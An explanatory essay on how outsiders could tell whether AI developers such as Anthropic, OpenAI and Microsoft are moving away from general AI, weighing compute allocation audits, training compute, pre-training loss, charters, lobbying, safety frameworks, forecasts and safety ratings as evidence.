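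In one of Dean and Larsen's invented examples, a company that isn't slowing down spends 66 per cent of its computing on making models more capable. A company that is slowing down spends 20 per cent on this, and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. Dean and Larsen warn that a company could cheat by using chips outside the system or by mislabelling research. They think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then. That would be enough to confirm a fall from 66 per cent to 20, but an apparent fall from 66 to 62 might be due to measurement error.

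Their method measures pace, so a company that moved all its research from general models to medical ones could report the same total as before. To measure breadth, the method would also have to divide this research into general and single-field work. Suppose a company uses 50 units of computing to train a general base model, then 5 units each to tune it for medicine and law. An auditor who classifies the work by what the company trained would count 83 per cent of the computing as general, while one who classifies it by the medical and legal products the company sold would count none. Classifying by what the company trained is better, because the base model has general abilities whatever the products are called.

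### Commitments and preferences

Pay and hiring can show priorities that a company hasn't announced. A developer that had really specialised would need fewer people to train general models, and some of them would probably leave for rivals. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that Anthropic's transfer of many researchers from capability work to safety mattered, as well as the delay. The company probably gave up more by moving them than it would by making a statement, but the move is again a sign about pace and safety, and the company can reverse it.

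Recruits' choice of employer is more reliable evidence than the reasons they give for it. Amodei writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz mostly approves, but worries that some candidates name a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which misleads rivals about how important the practice is.

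The strength of a promise in a charter depends on who can enforce it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing and start helping if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first. It left the details to later agreements and named no outsider who could enforce the promise. A contract can be stronger. If a developer promised a hospital group that it would train no broader model for five years, and had to pay the group a large sum if it did, the group would have the right to object and a reason to do so.

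As evidence of a change in strategy, securities filings fall somewhere between a charter and a contract. Investors can sue over materially false statements, so executives have to be more careful than in a blog post. The most informative passages would be those about where the company expects to earn its money and what it has agreed to buy. If a developer told investors it was leaving general AI but kept ordering chips for larger general models, it would need to explain the contradiction.

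Lobbying is more convincing when a company supports a rule that would burden it more than its competitors. In June 2026 Anthropic began recommending that rules for large developers apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold it had used when it supported a California law. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will accept more regulation, but a developer can obey such rules and keep building general models.

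Giving up an ability that competitors sell would be stronger evidence than any of these, if the company also stopped using it internally. If Anthropic stopped selling coding agents but kept them for its own engineers, it would lose a great deal of business to its rivals but could still automate its research, which is the strategy that most worries Suleyman and Aguirre.

### Why training compute is a weak indicator

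The amount of compute a company uses for training doesn't show what kind of model it is trying to build, and is becoming a worse guide to how capable the model will be. Its advantage as an indicator is that it is hard to hide. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

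Kaplan (2026) published some of Anthropic's figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability from the same compute. McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude needed.

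An illustrative calculation shows how this could mislead an observer. Suppose a company halves the compute in its next training run while its methods become three times as efficient. Its effective compute is then:

0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times the previous level

Someone who looked only at the chips might conclude that the company was retreating from general AI, even though its next general model would be more capable than the last.

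Kaplan's figures are also consistent with very large training runs. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" models could exclude the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable. backslashN considered the figures bad news for international agreements that rely on counting chips, since a developer outside such an agreement might need less computing than the drafters had assumed.

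Total spending is also hard to interpret. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. These increases don't suggest a retreat from building general capability, but a company's spending could also rise if it stopped developing new models and served many more customers with its old ones.

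In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure, pre-training loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before post-training. He suggested that companies agree on common limits for this loss and not go below them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. If a company abandoned general models, its loss on general text should also stop falling.

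Kaplan welcomes the data but notes that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on that index, against o3's 149. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan also fears that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could create new safety problems.

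Pretraining loss could badly mislead someone looking for a change of strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI was still pursuing general AI during that time, and was making its general models much better through post-training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's measure fell by 0.022 per year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year since then. OpenAI tested all the models on code from its own codebase, and it admits that the sample was small, so the exact rate is uncertain.

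Scores in many unrelated fields would be a better measure of a finished model's breadth. If a developer's best model improved at medicine for two years while its scores in law, programming and history stayed the same, specialisation would be a likely explanation. Outsiders can run such tests, but only on models the company releases.

### Specialised names, hospital partners and safety codes

Specialised product names are weak evidence that a company has changed strategy, because it would also use them to attract new customers to its general models. Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Services in July 2025 and Claude for Life Sciences that October, both based on its general models, and has since released several more capable general models.

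Medical partnerships are also weak evidence of a change in strategy. Microsoft's work with the Mayo Clinic fits Suleyman's plan well, but the Mayo Clinic also began a ten-year partnership with Google in 2019, and Google went on to build Gemini, a general-purpose model. A partnership would be stronger evidence if the developer trained a medical model from scratch and cut its general research to pay for it.

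Safety codes are common among companies with very different strategies. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated February 2026, grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and 15 other developers made in May 2024. The others included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all continued to build general models. Under the framework, Microsoft tests its most advanced models for general reasoning, mathematics, software engineering and the ability to plan and use tools. It would need these tests much less if it built only narrow systems.

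The framework also commits Microsoft to pause development if it finds a risk that it can't reduce enough. If Microsoft paused a promising general model for that reason, and outsiders could confirm it, that would be much better evidence of a change in strategy than the commitment. So would canceling a model because it broke the newer Code of Conduct.

### Signs that companies are moving further towards general AI

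Some events would suggest that companies were moving further from specialised systems under human control:

- A company lets its agents make payments, release software or delete records without the approval it used to require.
- A company that calls itself a specialist launches a general model as capable as the leaders'.
- A developer merges its specialised models into a general one, or closes a specialised team whose work is unfinished.
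- A developer shortens the wait before a new model can help to build the next one.
- A company gives up a limit on its models soon after a competitor starts to win its customers.

Microsoft has already merged three specialist models to make MAI-Thinking-1, but a general model that beat Claude and GPT would be stronger evidence that it had abandoned its 2025 strategy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Microsoft will specialise, and that the chance of it launching such a model is 5 per cent if it specialises and 50 per cent if it doesn't. After a launch, their estimate that Microsoft will specialise should fall to about 1 per cent. Another general model from OpenAI would change estimates very little, since almost everyone expects one.

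Looser limits on autonomy are harder to interpret. A company might stop asking people to approve an action because it has built a reliable way to undo it, which would leave people with about as much control as before. Removing the approval step without adding any other protection would be a clearer sign of a change in strategy, especially if the action was irreversible.

### Forecasts and company ratings

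Public forecasts are mostly about when general AI will arrive. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has asked "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" since 2020. Forecasters might predict a date several years later than before because they expect companies to change strategy, or because they think the technology has proved harder than expected.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that, if developers don't deliberately slow down, AI will become able to replace a company's whole research staff in 2027. Because they assume that the present strategy continues, their forecast isn't evidence that it will.

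Amodei believes that people can build AI safely, and writes of his company, Anthropic, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't specify what evidence would change his mind, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is close to stopping.

A more useful question for forecasters would name a company and a date. For example, they could ask whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google will go all of 2027 without releasing a general model that beats its best 2026 model on an agreed set of tests. A "yes" could also result from a slowdown or a technical failure, so forecasters would also need to ask whether the company had moved most of its research computing to single-field systems.

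The best-known independent ratings measure safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a C+, the highest grade, and reported that "none scored above D in Existential Safety planning". In December 2025 it graded eight developers, not including Microsoft.

The index covers matters such as risk assessment, governance and openness, so a company can get a better grade without becoming more specialised. OpenAI's overall grade rose from C to C+ in the five months between the two editions, and the company released GPT-5 during that time.
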